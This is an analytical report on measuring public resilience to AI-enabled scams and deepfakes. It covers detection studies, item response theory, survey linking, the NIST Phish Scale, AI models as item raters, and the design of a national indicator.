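Scam losses leave out some of the harm done by AI-enabled deception. A fabricated speech can mislead voters without costing them money, and a sexual deepfake can do lasting damage to the person it depicts even if nobody uses it for blackmail. A country could therefore halve its scam losses while both of these problems grew.

Household surveys also miss employers' losses. The finance director in Singapore who sent US$499,000 to scammers in March 2025 would probably have answered "no" to a question about losing household money. The FBI's data cover such cases. Business email compromise, in which criminals typically impersonate an executive or supplier to divert a payment, cost its victims $3 billion in 2025.

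The amount of money lost is an incomplete measure of the harm done even by ordinary scams. In Gallup's survey, 73% of people in affected households said the experience had harmed their mental health or wellbeing. Almost four in ten of those whose household had recovered all the money still described the scam as a moderate or severe financial hardship, perhaps because they had gone without the money for days or weeks.

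Loss records also leave out harm caused by distrust. One woman told Gallup that, after a fraudulent advert on social media, she was afraid to buy her daughter's birthday jewellery from another online shop. That shop's lost sale will never appear in the loss figures. FTC staff telephone older people who seem to be in the middle of a scam by someone impersonating the agency, and find it hard to convince them that this time the caller is genuine. If someone hangs up on the real FTC and keeps paying the impostor, the later payments may eventually appear in the figures.

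## How scores change meaning as AI generators improve

Losses per scam contact account for how many scams people encounter, but not for how convincing each one is. Test scores have a similar weakness. If a country's average falls from 87% to 81%, its people may have become worse at recognising fakes, or the fakes in the test may have become more convincing. At least four things can cause this kind of drift, and their effects differ between frozen items, which stay identical across survey waves, and refreshed items, which researchers remake for each wave using current generators and scams.

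| What changes | Score on frozen items | Score on refreshed items |
|---|---|---|
| New fakes are harder to recognise | No direct effect | Falls |
| People learn the flaws of older fakes | Rises | Rises only if new fakes share those flaws |
| Test items leak or become familiar | Rises | No effect while the new items stay secret |
| Cameras and apps process genuine photographs with AI | May change, as people revise their idea of what a photograph looks like | Probably falls, as genuine and fake images look more alike |

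All four can happen at once and partly cancel out, so a flat score doesn't show that nothing has changed.

### Newer generators are not always harder to recognise

*From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, October 2026) reports a test of 524 adults on faces from five generators. Three were generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type of generator that learns by trying to fool a second network. The others were Stable Diffusion 3.5 and the image generator in GPT-5. Each participant saw fakes from one randomly assigned generator. Participants judged some faces one at a time and also picked the real face from pairs. Guessing would give 50% on either task.

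| Generator | Year | Accuracy on single faces | Accuracy on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 2020 | 57% | 62% |
| StyleGAN3 | 2021 | 65% | 67% |
| GRAM-HD | 2023 | 72% | 79% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 2024 | 89% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 78% | 85% |

Faces from the oldest generator were the hardest to identify as fake. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the kind of flaw each generator leaves. GAN faces tend to have small local errors, such as hair that merges with skin, while the two newest generators give faces a polished, idealised look that untrained people notice quickly.

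The choice of genuine photographs probably contributed too. They came from Flickr-Faces-HQ, the collection used to train the standard versions of StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3. Fakes from those generators therefore imitated the kind of photograph that appeared beside them, while Stable Diffusion and GPT-5 generated faces from written descriptions. The order of the generators might have been different with other genuine photographs. The single-face test before participants were trained also seems to have used only five fakes per generator, although the test with pairs of faces, which used different images, gave the same order.

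In the German study *What you see is not what you get anymore*, Högemann, Betke and Thomas (2025) showed 104 adults 25 photographs and 25 AI-generated pictures of landscapes, buildings and interiors. Participants identified 87% of the pictures made by Kolors as AI-generated, but only 29% of those made by FLUX.1-dev, one of the better generators. The average for the other three generators was about 75%.

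This result doesn't show a steady decline over time either. Kolors was the easiest of the five generators to recognise, although it came out after two of the others. The order of difficulty did match the public quality ranking from which Högemann and colleagues chose the generators, with FLUX.1-dev first and Kolors fifth. However, only FLUX.1-dev differed reliably from other generators, and each generator supplied just five images.

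Generators from the same period can also differ widely in how easily people detect their images. The legal evidence images in *Can You Trust What You See?* came from six generators that were all current in late 2025 or early 2026. Participants recognised 93% of the images from Qwen-Image-Plus as AI-generated, but only 48.5% of those from Gemini 3 Pro Image.

The instructions given to a generator also affect how hard its images are to detect. The prompts for the legal evidence images asked for ordinary defects such as poor lighting and cluttered backgrounds. A scammer who does the same could remove much of the polished look that gave away the newer generators' images in the face test. A generator's release date therefore doesn't reliably predict how hard its images are to detect, so a survey that refreshes its items has to measure the difficulty of the new ones.

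The fall in accuracy is clearer for automated detectors. In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) ran six detectors on images that users of the social network X had flagged as misleading between 2023 and 2025. From early 2023 to late 2025, the share of AI-generated images caught fell from 75% to 39% for RINE, a specialised detector, and from 82% to 62% for Gemma 3, a general-purpose model from Google.

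The detectors stayed the same throughout, so the images must account for the fall. Some of it may be due to leakage, because the general-purpose models could have seen the older images during training. These figures describe an observer that never learns, so they can't show how human accuracy changed over the same three years, when people may have been learning.

### Learned cues and familiar items

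Guo and colleagues also tested whether people can learn to recognise these faces. Some participants watched a five-minute video and practised spotting the flaws of all five generators. Others had a shorter lesson on the flaws of the one generator they would be tested on. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy on single faces.

| Generator | After general training | After training on that generator |
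|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | +11.1 | +10.4 |
| StyleGAN3 | +6.7 | +14.1 |
| GRAM-HD | +4.5 | +13.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | −6.8 | +8.0 |
| GPT-5 | +0.6 | +11.9 |

Training on one generator gave the larger gain in four of these five comparisons on single faces, though the advantage was statistically reliable only for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and GPT-5. On pairs of faces, it gave the larger gain in all five.

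General training made people worse at the Stable Diffusion test because they rejected more genuine photographs. They also rejected more of them in the StyleGAN3 and GPT-5 tests. Many of the cues they had learned didn't apply to the fakes they were shown. In a sample of images with spectacles, for example, the spectacles had mismatched sides in more than half of the images from each GAN but in none from Stable Diffusion 3.5 or GPT-5. A public that had learned to check for mismatched spectacles would do better on a fixed set of GAN faces but not on faces from newer generators.

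People may also pick up useful cues without training. Kim and Kim found that people who said they encountered AI-generated content more often were somewhat more accurate at judging the study's portraits, although people who are already good at spotting such content may simply notice more of it. Högemann and colleagues' participants were about as accurate overall as those in several earlier studies, despite facing newer generators. This could mean that the public has improved about as fast as the generators, but the evidence is weak because the studies used such different images. On the Reddit forum that Elmas followed for a year, members caught more AI-generated items over time, but they also rejected more real ones.

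Gains from training can last. In the face study, 342 of the 524 participants returned five months later and repeated their final test. None of the 20 comparisons between the two sittings showed a statistically significant decline, but with about 34 people per group, a moderate decline could have gone unnoticed. The people who returned may also have been more interested in the subject than those who didn't.

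The repeated test used the same images, so some participants may have remembered them. Guo and colleagues therefore added 20 unseen single images from the same generator. The results were broadly similar, so familiarity with particular faces probably explains little of the lasting gain. But the follow-up included no newer generators, so it didn't test whether the training would help against one released since.

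Leaked answers are a greater danger for tests that remain online. According to Kim and colleagues, the images from the portrait study have been public since August 2025, in files that reveal which ones are fake. Few people would memorise 210 portraits, but an AI model could have learned the labels during training. People are more likely to learn the answers to a survey with only one or two items, since a single news report could reveal them.

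### When genuine photographs change

Many phones now merge several exposures into one picture, smooth skin and remove noise with machine-learning software. Editing apps can remove a passer-by or replace closed eyes with open ones from another shot. The photo may still be a faithful record of what happened, but it can have features that people associate with AI.

If phones smooth the skin in more real photographs, skin and surface texture could become a less reliable cue for spotting fakes. It was the only visual cue associated with higher accuracy in the portrait study. People who rely on it would either reject more real photographs or stop trusting it and accept more fakes.

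Most tests are poorly suited to detecting this change. Both the portrait study and the five-generator study took their photographs of real faces from Flickr-Faces-HQ, a dataset from 2019. A survey that updated its fake images but kept these photographs would miss any effect of newer phone cameras.

Chrysidis and colleagues found that detectors wrongly flagged genuine images at a fairly stable rate between 2023 and 2025. This is only slightly reassuring, because the genuine images in the study had been posted with misleading captions, and many such images are old photographs presented as new. Detectors may also react to different features than people do.

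Heavier processing also makes the right answer less certain. If software has replaced one person's expression in a group photograph, the test maker has to decide whether to mark "AI" as wrong. If that rule changes between waves, scores will change even if people give the same answers.

### Separating ability from difficulty

Testing agencies use item response theory to estimate people's ability and the difficulty of test items on the same scale. A common version of the formula is

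P(correct) = g + (1 − g) / (1 + exp[−a(θ − b)])

The symbols mean:

- P(correct) is the chance that a given person answers a given item correctly.
- θ (theta) is the person's ability. Analysts often set the average in the first wave to 0 and the standard deviation to 1.
- b is the item's difficulty, on the same scale as ability.
- a is the item's discrimination, or how steeply the chance of success rises with ability.
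- g is the chance of success for someone with very little ability. It is 0.5 if that person guesses between two answers.
- exp is the exponential function, so exp[x] is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x.

When a person's ability equals an item's difficulty, their chance of success is halfway between g and 1, or 75% if g is 0.5. With the same g, someone one unit more able has an 87% chance if a is 1 and a 94% chance if a is 2. An item with a higher a therefore better separates people whose ability is close to its difficulty.

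Högemann and colleagues used a related model with a separate term for each participant and each image. In a preliminary analysis, differences between images accounted for about 24% of the variation in whether answers were correct, and differences between people accounted for less than 1%. Because answers about the same image were so similar, the 5,200 answers contained only about as much information as 197 independent ones. If the five FLUX.1-dev images had been as easy to recognise as those from Kolors, the same participants would have recognised 80% of the fakes instead of 68%.

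### Frozen and refreshed series

Suppose a survey has items with a = 1 and g = 0.5. Between two waves, average ability rises from 0.5 to 1.0, while fakes made with current tools become one unit harder. For simplicity, everyone in the table has the average ability.

| | Ability, θ | Difficulty, b | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wave | 0.5 | −0.5 | 87% |
| Second wave, frozen items | 1.0 | −0.5 | 91% |
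| Second wave, refreshed items | 1.0 | 0.5 | 81% |

Newspapers could correctly report either that people had become better at spotting fakes or that they now missed more of them. The frozen series measures how well people spot first-wave fakes, while the refreshed series measures how well they spot current ones, which depends on both their ability and the generators. If ability had stayed at 0.5, the score on refreshed items would have fallen to 75%, so learning offset about half of the loss.

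Frozen items fit Bernardi and colleagues' definition of adaptation more closely, because it holds the threat constant. But they gradually stop representing what people encounter. If the OECD repeated Truth Quest's twelve GPT-4 texts in 2030, it would learn how well people judge AI writing from 2023. If Ofcom keeps its mock email unchanged, the result can't show how people would respond to phishing emails AI can write now.

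Refreshed items stay relevant, but they aren't enough to explain why a score changed. The formula depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding one unit to everyone's ability and to every item's difficulty leaves all expected scores unchanged. A fall from 87% to 81% on entirely new items could therefore mean either that ability rose by 0.5 and difficulty by 1.0, as in the example, or that difficulty stayed the same and ability fell by 0.5.

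A refreshed series may also eventually have no differences left to measure. In *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection*, Aczel, Vettor and colleagues (2025) prove that if fakes follow the same statistical distribution as genuine images, no detector can be more accurate than one that always chooses the more common kind. With equal numbers of each, the best possible accuracy is 50%. If 2% of images are fake, calling every image real gives 98% accuracy but catches no fakes.

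The same limit applies to a person who sees only the image. Differences between people's scores on an image-only test would be due to luck, however many people took it. The proof doesn't limit what someone can learn by also looking up who posted the image.

### Linking one wave to the next

Linking puts scores from different sets of items on one scale. The usual method is to include some old items, called anchors, among the new ones. In the example, people in the second wave score 91% on the anchors. If the anchors are still as difficult as before, average ability must now be 1.0. At that ability, an 81% score on the new items means their difficulty is 0.5.

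This fails if the anchors have drifted. Suppose the old items leaked, which lowered their difficulty from −0.5 to −1.0, and nobody's ability changed. People would still score 91% on the anchors, but only 75% on the new items.

| In the second wave | True value | Value that linking gives |
|---|---|---|
| Average ability | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Difficulty of old items | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Difficulty of new items | 0.5 | 1.0 |

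The survey would show an improvement that didn't happen and exaggerate how much harder the new fakes were. The same error would occur if people had learned to spot flaws found only in the old fakes. They would have become better at recognising those fakes but not the new ones, and a model with a single ability parameter can't represent that difference.

Analysts can catch some anchor drift by comparing the anchors with each other. If most anchors become four points easier and one becomes fifteen points easier, that one has probably leaked or appeared in a popular lesson, and analysts can remove it. This won't work if all the anchors drift together, which is especially likely when they were made with a single generator.

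A survey can also link waves with an overlap sample, a random group that takes the complete old and new sets in the same session, half starting with each set. Because the same people answer both sets, a difference in scores must come from the items. If they scored 91% on the old set and 81% on the new one, the new set would be one unit harder for these people now.

An overlap sample measures the gap between the sets directly, even if ability has changed since the first wave, but it can't show whether the old set has become easier since then. In the example with the leak, the overlap group would find the new set 1.5 units harder than the old one, although the gap would have been only 1.0 before the leak.

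Researchers could make twice as many items as they need for the first wave, divide them at random and keep half in reserve. If the used half became easier by the second wave and the reserve didn't, leakage would be the likely cause. If both halves became easier, people would probably have learned something about fakes from that period. Giving the overlap group both old and recent genuine photographs would also show whether phone processing had changed how people judge real ones.

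### Scores below chance

With g set at 0.5, the formula can't produce a score below 50%, but people recognised only 29% of the FLUX.1-dev pictures. An analyst could fit that result by setting g to 0 and giving those pictures a high difficulty. The larger problem is that a single ability value can't represent someone who calls nearly everything fake, and so does well on fakes and badly on genuine items.

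Modelling the two kinds of item separately solves this. In a simple version, each person has an ability, θ, and a level of suspicion, s:

fake item: P("fake") = 1 / (1 + exp[−(θ + s − b)])

genuine item: P("real") = 1 / (1 + exp[−(θ − s − b)])

Suspicion (s) raises the chance of a right answer on fakes and lowers it on genuine items. Suppose a person's ability is 0.5 above the difficulty of every item. With s = 0, the person gets 62% of both fakes and genuine items right. If s rises to 1, the person gets 82% of the fakes and 38% of the genuine items right. On a test with only fakes, the person's score would rise by 20 points even though their ability hadn't changed.

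Linking scores across test sets then requires both fake and genuine anchor items. Otherwise, if people became more suspicious, their scores would change in the same way as if the new set had easier fakes and harder genuine items.

Separate results for real and synthetic images also show whether a low score means that people can't tell them apart. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, participants called 48.5% of the Gemini 3 Pro Image pictures synthetic, but only 35.8% of the genuine images. The paper describes the 48.5% as indistinguishable from chance, but participants could tell the two kinds of image apart slightly. Their sensitivity (d′) was about 0.3, and zero would mean they couldn't tell them apart at all.

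For FLUX.1-dev, sensitivity was about −0.3. Participants suspected 29% of its pictures and 41% of the genuine photographs of being fake, so its pictures looked more authentic to them than the genuine ones. The answers they were most confident in were the least accurate.

Test makers usually treat an item as faulty and remove it if people who do well on the rest of the test do worse on it than other people do. But a fake that produces this pattern might be one of the most realistic items in the test, because it defeats the cues that generally work. Removing every such item would make the test more reliable, but the test would then overstate how well people detect current fakes.

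### Rating phishing emails before anyone sees them

Estimating difficulty from people's answers takes time and exposes the items. The *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a scale that rates phishing emails from their content by combining two scores.

For the first, a rater counts cues in the email. The 23 kinds of cue fall into five groups: errors, technical indicators such as a disguised link, visual presentation, language and content, and common tactics such as an offer that is too good to be true. Every instance counts, so three spelling mistakes and two grammatical ones add five to the count. An email with fewer cues rates as harder to detect.

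The other score measures premise alignment, or how well the email's story fits the recipients' work, their organisation and current events. For example, a fake invoice is more plausible to an accounts department than to a laboratory. The rater then combines the two scores into an overall difficulty rating.

Ratings like these would make click rates easier to interpret, because the rate can depend heavily on the email, as it did at UC San Diego Health. The scale can also reflect some of what AI contributes, since a chatbot that corrects the spelling, greets the recipient by name and adds a full signature removes several cues. The premise alignment rating can change even when the email doesn't, because a message about a tax refund is more believable in tax season.

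However, the scale treats every cue as making an email easier to detect, even though Dawkins and Jacobs define cues as features that either alert people or compel them to click. An urgent request that seems to come from a supervisor therefore gains at least two cues, but urgency and authority may be what persuades people.

Links raise the same difficulty. *What You See is Not What You Get* (2023) compared versions of one email sent to randomly chosen groups in an organisation that uses the Phish Scale. One version showed the unfamiliar web address in full, and another hid it behind a button labelled "Release held emails". The button adds a cue because it hides the true address, but it also removes the strange address that might have alerted a careful reader.

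NIST researchers developed the scale from the results of phishing exercises and later studied it with the staff who run such exercises. A scale's agreement with the data used to build it is only weak support for it. A stronger test would be to have raters score new emails before anyone sends them, then check whether the ratings predict click rates in other organisations.

*Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026) provides data for a cheaper check. Its participants each judged 84 phishing and 85 legitimate emails, so researchers can compare the number of warning signals in each email with how often people judged it correctly. Each email received only about 26 judgements, so the estimate for an email that 80% of people would judge correctly could easily be off by 15 points. The participants also knew they were looking for phishing, so the emails that fooled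 them may not be the ones that would fool a busy employee.

The scale would need further work before it could be used to compare countries or years. Dawkins and Jacobs advise organisations to adapt it to their own staff, so the same email can correctly receive different ratings at two organisations. A national survey would need one fixed procedure and several raters per email. A fair test also needs genuine messages, which the scale doesn't cover.

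### Could AI models rate the items?

AI models could rate thousands of images in a day, and some are now better than people at this kind of task. In July 2026, Kim and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol judged 92.8% of their portraits correctly, compared with 88.5% for adults in their twenties. But a useful rater has to predict which images fool people, and a model can judge images more accurately than people do without being able to predict their mistakes.

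Some evidence suggests that the same generators are difficult for both people and AI models. People recognised 80% of the ChatGPT-4o portraits and 89% of the Imagen 3 portraits, and 15 of the 19 models that Kim and colleagues tested also did worse on ChatGPT-4o. This is encouraging but limited, because with only two generators the models' order would match people's half the time by chance.

The legal evidence images allow a better comparison, with six generators and four AI models.

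| Image generator | Fakes recognised by people | Fakes recognised by AI models, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 49% | 6% |
| Flux 2 Max | 51% | 20% |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 53% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 62% | 40% |
| Hunyuan Image 3.0 | 83% | 86% |
| Qwen-Image-Plus | 93% | 98% |

The two rankings are nearly identical, although the percentages differ widely for the hardest generators. An AI model could therefore give a reasonable idea of which of two batches is harder, but not of the score people would get.

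Agreement on individual images was much weaker. The correlation between people's and AI models' correctness was only 0.26 to 0.34, compared with 0.66 to 0.84 between the AI models. The true correlation with people is probably higher, because most of the fakes had only one or two human judgements, and such unreliable data lowers a correlation.

People and AI models also made different mistakes. One participant rejected a fake showing burnt toast with freshly diced tomatoes because nobody would serve the two together, but all four models accepted it with high confidence. People mistook ordinary creases and warped paper in genuine receipts for signs of AI, while the models accepted every genuine receipt, so AI ratings would not have revealed how difficult those receipts are for people.

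Better vision could make a model less useful as a rater. Claude Fable 5 recognised all 132 AI-generated portraits in the July 2026 test, so its answers don't show which portraits were harder, although its confidence ratings might. Models' answers can also be unstable. When Kim and colleagues varied the labelled examples they gave models beforehand, about a quarter of the answers changed at least once over six runs. Averaging several runs would reduce this instability, but it wouldn't correct for a model that consistently relies on different cues from the ones people use.

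Researchers also can't replace survey participants with a model told to imitate them. Kim and colleagues told four models to answer like a typical participant in their twenties or their sixties. The models' accuracy changed by less than four points, while the real age groups differed by about 23. Kim and Kim found that people's accuracy fell faster with age on ChatGPT-4o portraits than on Imagen 3 portraits. A new generator may therefore widen the gap between age groups, and an AI rater might not reveal it.

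Survey designers could still use AI models to sort a large pool of images roughly by difficulty, then have a few hundred people of different ages judge the shortlisted images. They would have to compare the models' predictions with people's judgments again for each new generator, because a model that predicted human mistakes on last year's fakes may become less accurate as the fakes change.

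## What a valid national indicator would need

Linking can make scores from different years comparable, but the comparison is worth funding only if somebody will act on it. An indicator is a number that an organisation publishes repeatedly to show the state of a population and how it changes. Because validity depends on how people interpret a score, designers have to start from the decision the number should inform. A figure that helps an education minister judge whether a course works may be of no use to a bank regulator deciding whether payment delays are long enough.

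### Who would act on it

Several British public bodies have plans that call for such a number. One is *A Safe, Informed Digital Nation* (2026), the media literacy action plan from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). One of its intended outcomes is that by 2029 "more people can confidently recognise misinformation and disinformation". The plan contains no baseline, numerical target or named survey for judging this. In Ofcom's surveys, confidence in recognising AI-generated content has risen since 2023, while the share responding safely to a mock scam email has fallen. DSIT could therefore report success or failure depending on which question it chose. In the plan's foreword, ministers acknowledge that people who feel confident about spotting misinformation can struggle to recognise fake profiles.

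The plan also includes a review, from April 2026 to March 2027, of evidence on misinformation and how to measure it. If DSIT waits for that review before choosing a measure, the first results will probably arrive at least a year into the three-year plan, leaving little time to observe a change.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government's research body for AI risks, has a team that advises ministers on societal resilience. *Navigating the uncharted* lists fraud and crime among the team's four priorities and sets out plans for risk indicators and studies of which groups are most vulnerable. *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* describes AISI's tests of how far text-based models can help with three complex crimes. It also notes that reports of real fraud don't always include how well existing defences performed. A public indicator could supply some of that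 information.

*UK plans information defence centre as AI deepfake threat grows* (McConvey, 2026) reports that the government plans a National Centre for Information Defence to detect and disrupt information attacks by hostile states. The centre is another possible user of the indicator, and would find figures on which footage people believe more useful than figures on scam payments.

| Possible user | Decision | Useful number | Result that should prompt action |
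|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT | Whether to extend, change or drop a campaign | Sensitivity and checking, among people randomly offered the campaign and people not offered it | No gain, or a gain in suspicion alone |
| AISI | Where to direct research and warnings | Detection of current fakes compared with older ones | Most people miss a new kind of fake |
| A payments regulator | How long banks should hold unusual payments | Losses per scam contact, and the share of scam payments that banks stop | Losses rise although people respond as before |
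| National Centre for Information Defence | When to publish a correction | Belief in genuine and fabricated footage | Many people reject the genuine footage |

Each user of the indicator should decide in advance how large a change would matter. Otherwise officials can easily explain away a bad result or celebrate a trivial one.

Much of the data governments have now is about perceptions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current resilience efforts "uneven and largely untested" and argues that knowing a society's initial preparedness can help in designing and evaluating measures. But its own chart of preparedness comes from a World Economic Forum survey that asked 409 people in 57 countries, about seven per country, for their views on readiness for cyberattacks. *Perceived risk of victimisation by artificial intelligence enabled crimes* reports that half of respondents to the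 Australian Cybercrime Survey were worried about AI harming them or about AI-enabled crime, and that nearly one in five expected it to happen to them within 12 months. An increase in that worry could mean that the danger had grown or that people had become better informed.

The evaluation of Ofcom's strategy has a similar limit. In *Mid-term Evaluation of Ofcom's Three-year Media Literacy Strategy 2024-2027*, Barratt (2026) found "good progress" towards understanding and measuring media literacy better. Part of the evidence is a survey of organisations and individuals in Ofcom's network, in which 44 of 52 respondents agreed that their own understanding had improved. Only 7% of the network replied, and Barratt treats the result as indicative. Ofcom's redesign of its annual survey is a more substantial development, and should allow the survey to reach a wider range of people and report more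 results for particular groups.

Barratt also warns against relying on trainees' confidence. Some participants in earlier training may have overrated themselves beforehand because they didn't yet know what they lacked. Someone who rates their skill at 4 out of 5 both before and after a course may have learned a great deal. One remedy is to ask for both ratings afterwards, but people who have given up their time may then exaggerate how much they gained, so Barratt also recommends methods other than self-report. The same caution applies to the training that about 800 local authority staff received in 2025, after which almost everyone who gave feedback felt better able to deal with misleading information.

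Better measurement would matter more if governments came to rely on resilience. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience "the most neglected component" of the defences against AI risks and argue that it must become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they doubt that society can depend on aligning models or restricting access to them. If they are right, governments will need to spend much more on resilience and to find out which spending works.

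### Does spotting fakes unaided still matter?

People disagree about what a resilience indicator should measure. Some favour testing unaided detection because people often have nothing else to rely on. A grandmother who answers a call from a crying "grandson" has no label to inspect, and her bank may see only an ordinary transfer. Payment safeguards can't stop someone from believing a fabricated speech or sharing a fake intimate image. People also tend not to check something unless it seems odd. *Building Resilience to Misinformation* (2026) cites work by Shen and colleagues (2019) to argue that digital media literacy is the only meaningful defence individuals have against manipulated news images.

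On this view, the indicator should measure people's sensitivity and response bias on current fakes, under the conditions in which they would encounter them. For a cloned voice, that might mean ten seconds of speech over a poor phone line.

Critics argue that unaided detection is failing as a defence. As fakes become more like genuine recordings, people have less to detect from the content alone, and the next generator may not produce the flaws that a course teaches them to spot. Calling a grandson back on his usual number exposes a perfect voice clone as easily as a poor one. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* adds that media literacy programmes are hard to scale, reach only people who choose to take part, and may leave them overconfident. Critics would measure how often people confirm a request by another route, how many accounts have two-step verification, how many suspicious payments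 banks hold, and how many files still carry provenance data when they reach a viewer.

Expert opinion doesn't settle what an indicator should measure. In *The Verification Crisis* (2026), experts rated the effectiveness of public literacy at 4.8 out of 7 and of watermarks and provenance at 4.2, while 38% ranked technical detection tools as the least effective approach. That ranking concerns software rather than people, and literacy can include checking as well as spotting flaws. Provenance also has limits. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) reports an internal analysis in which combining several methods could add to their benefits, but for some risks every method had a low expected benefit. Counting files with provenance data would therefore show how widely a tool had spread, but not how many people it had protected.

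The two positions are closer than they appear, because doubt and checking can each make up for a lack of the other. Suppose half of the people who receive a fake call doubt it and hang up, and a fifth of the rest routinely check it anyway. That leaves 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% exposed. If better clones cut the share who doubt to 20%, checking among the rest would have to rise from 20% to 50% to keep exposure at 40%. An indicator would therefore need to measure both detection and checking, because the detection rate determines how much checking people need to do and the checking rate shows whether they do it.

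A government should measure detection as well as checking and institutional safeguards, but set targets only for the last two. Detection scores are more useful as a warning of how heavily people must rely on those other defences. Britain's action plan partly reverses these priorities. Its "Stop! Think Fraud" campaign advises people to check whether an approach is genuine and to set up two-step verification. People who follow this advice may be no better at recognising a fake, so the plan's stated outcome could miss the campaign's main benefit.

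### A design that would work

A survey that met these needs would have seven parts:

- a probability sample that includes people who are offline or rarely online
- genuine and fake items of each kind
- separate results for sensitivity and response bias
- some tasks in which people may check before they answer
- a smaller group of volunteers who agree to field tests
- loss data for the same period
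- a public record of the items, their dates and the generators that made them

A probability sample gives every adult a known, nonzero chance of selection. Researchers can draw addresses at random from a national list, invite someone at each address, and send an interviewer to those who don't go online. An opt-in panel gives no chance to people who would never join one, and its members can't stand in for them, however carefully analysts weight the results. Some bias remains in a probability sample because many of those invited will refuse, but researchers at least know whom they failed to reach.

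The tasks also have to suit people who rarely use the internet. Otherwise, the survey would partly measure how familiar people are with online platforms. An interviewer could play these people a phone call or hand them a letter instead of showing them a social media profile.

In the checking tasks, respondents could use a simulated phone with a search page, the sender's profile and a contact list that includes their bank's real number. They would choose to comply, refuse or check first. Checking would take real time and produce evidence, and they would then make a final decision. Each person would handle some requests with these tools and some without, in random order. Suppose that without the tools, people refuse 60% of fake requests and accept 60% of genuine ones, and that with the tools both figures rise to 85%. Their sensitivity (d′) would rise from 0.5 to 2.1, and the difference would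 measure how much checking helped.

Some evidence suggests that such tasks would be informative. *Building Resilience to Misinformation* cites a study by Jones-Jang and colleagues (2021) in which objective tests of verification skill strongly predicted how well people told true news from false.

People will still check more readily in a survey than at work or during dinner, so the design includes field tests on volunteers who have consented in advance. If researchers sent one simulated scam to each of 1,000 volunteers, they could reliably detect a fall in compliance from 10% to about 6.5%. Detecting smaller changes would require more volunteers or several messages per volunteer.

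Loss data would come from existing surveys, police and banks. The indicator would also need an estimate of how many scam contacts people receive, so that a fall in attacks isn't mistaken for a rise in resilience. Researchers should publish how they chose each test item and what share of people judged it correctly. Items that will be reused have to stay secret for the time being, but outside auditors could inspect them.

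### How many people, and how many items

The share of people responding safely to Ofcom's mock scam email was 82% in the latest results. Suppose the true share falls to 79%. The number of people that each wave needs to detect this is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is 0.82 and p₂ is 0.79. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm. If nothing has changed, the survey will report a statistically significant change only 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power, which is the chance of detecting a real change of this size, at 80%. The answer is about 2,700 people per wave.

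This assumes a simple random sample, in which everyone has the same chance of selection. Real surveys often interview several people in the same area and give some answers more weight than others, so each interview adds less information. The design effect measures this loss. With a design effect of 1.5, a survey needs 1.5 times as many people, or about 4,100.

| Fall in the share responding safely | People per wave, simple random sample | People per wave, design effect of 1.5 |
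|---|---|---|
| 82% to 76% | 720 | 1,100 |
| 82% to 79% | 2,700 | 4,100 |
| 82% to 80.5% | 10,600 | 15,900 |

To detect a change half as large, a survey needs roughly four times as many participants. With 3,081 participants, as in 2024, and a design effect of 1.5, Ofcom would have about a two-in-three chance of detecting the three-point fall.

These figures apply only if the email stays the same. If researchers replace the items in each wave, the choice of items adds a further error that extra participants can't reduce. Suppose the share of people who judge an item correctly varies between items with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With 20 new items in each wave, the difference between two waves would have a standard error of about 4.7 points (15 × √(2/20)) from the choice of items alone. A three-point fall could easily result from that choice, even if every adult took the test.

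With 300 items per wave, that error drops to about 1.2 points, and each person could judge a random 20 of them. Some existing tests show everyone the same few items, and their money may be better spent on making more items than on interviewing more people.

### Several numbers or one index

There is a reasonable case for combining all these results into a single score, or index. Ministers and newspapers notice one number more readily than six, and a government that publishes six can draw attention to whichever has improved. If the components all reflect the same underlying quality, their average will also be steadier than any one of them.

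The components of resilience don't all reflect one quality, and a rise in some can lower others. In this invented example, the index is the unweighted average of four results.

| | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes rejected | 60% | 80% |
| Genuine items accepted | 80% | 60% |
| People who check before paying | 30% | 30% |
| Scam payments that banks stop | 50% | 50% |
| Index | 55 | 55 |

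The index hasn't changed, although people have become much more suspicious. Without the genuine items, it would have risen from 47 to 53. Different weights would give different results, and there is no objective way to decide how many stopped payments should offset one rejected news report.

A small set of numbers is therefore the better choice: sensitivity, response bias, the rate of correct decisions when checking is allowed, compliance in field tests, and losses per scam contact. For a headline figure, a government could lead with the share of adults who both refuse a fake request and accept a genuine one when allowed to check each. This figure needs no weights, and people can't raise it by refusing everything. It should appear beside the 25% that guessing would produce.

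### Gaming and teaching to the test

When a number determines budgets or reputations, people will try to improve the number rather than what it measures, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Without falsifying anything, an agency could choose slightly easier fakes, discard difficult items as faulty, count "somewhat confident" as confident, or survey people just after a campaign, while its lessons were fresh.

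It would be safest for an independent body to choose the items by a rule it publishes in advance. British law requires Ofcom both to promote media literacy and to research it, so its survey results partly reflect on its own work. There is no sign that this conflict of interest has distorted the results, but it would become more serious if a national target depended on them.

One possible rule is to draw items at random from the scams and false content that police and fact-checkers recorded in the previous six months. The source of the items would then affect the score. *What's the harm?* (2026), by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, reports that AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of what the charity examines. That share depends on what Full Fact chooses to check, so it can't serve as the base rate in people's feeds. Many of those fakes may also do little damage.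 Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, a project with the University of Westminster that AISI's Challenge Fund supported, is about classifying such content by harm. Such a classification could help researchers draw harmful items more often than trivial ones.

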